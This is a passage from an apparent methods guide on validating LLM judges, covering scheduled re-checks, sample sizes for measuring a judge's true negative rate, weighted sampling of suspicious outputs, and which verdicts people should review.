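For the sixth step, a team should also rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled outputs on a schedule, because providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues warn. This can reveal a change in the judge, but the team needs fresh labels for each new version of the graded system.

### How many outputs to label

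For a 95 percent confidence interval with a margin of e, the number of bad outputs needed to measure the TNR is

m₀ = 1.96² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / e².

The team doesn't know the TNR in advance, so it should assume 50 percent, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 5 points, this gives

m₀ = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 384.

If 7.5 percent of outputs are bad, as in the programming study, finding 384 bad ones by random sampling means labelling about 5,100 outputs (384 / 0.075). A random sample of 384 outputs would contain only about 29 bad ones, for a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. A validation set that looks large may therefore provide almost no information about leniency.

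A team can save labelling work by sampling more heavily from outputs that some other signal marks as suspicious, such as a failed automatic check or a user complaint. It should still sample some of the rest, record each output's chance of selection, and weight the results accordingly. Labelling only the outputs that the judge rejected would make its TNR appear to be 100 percent, because every bad output in that set is one the judge caught. Planted errors take less work to collect, but they may be easier or harder to notice than the system's real mistakes, so they can't replace real failures when measuring the TNR.

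### Which verdicts people should review

A result is worth reviewing when several judges disagree on it, when the verdict changes after the answers swap places, or when the score is high but the rationale cites nothing specific. In pairwise comparison, swapping the answers takes only one more call per pair.

But reviewing only these cases would miss errors that all the judges share. In the programming study, roughly 1 in 30 of the items that all 14 judges approved was bad. People will find those bad items only by checking some of the unanimous approvals.
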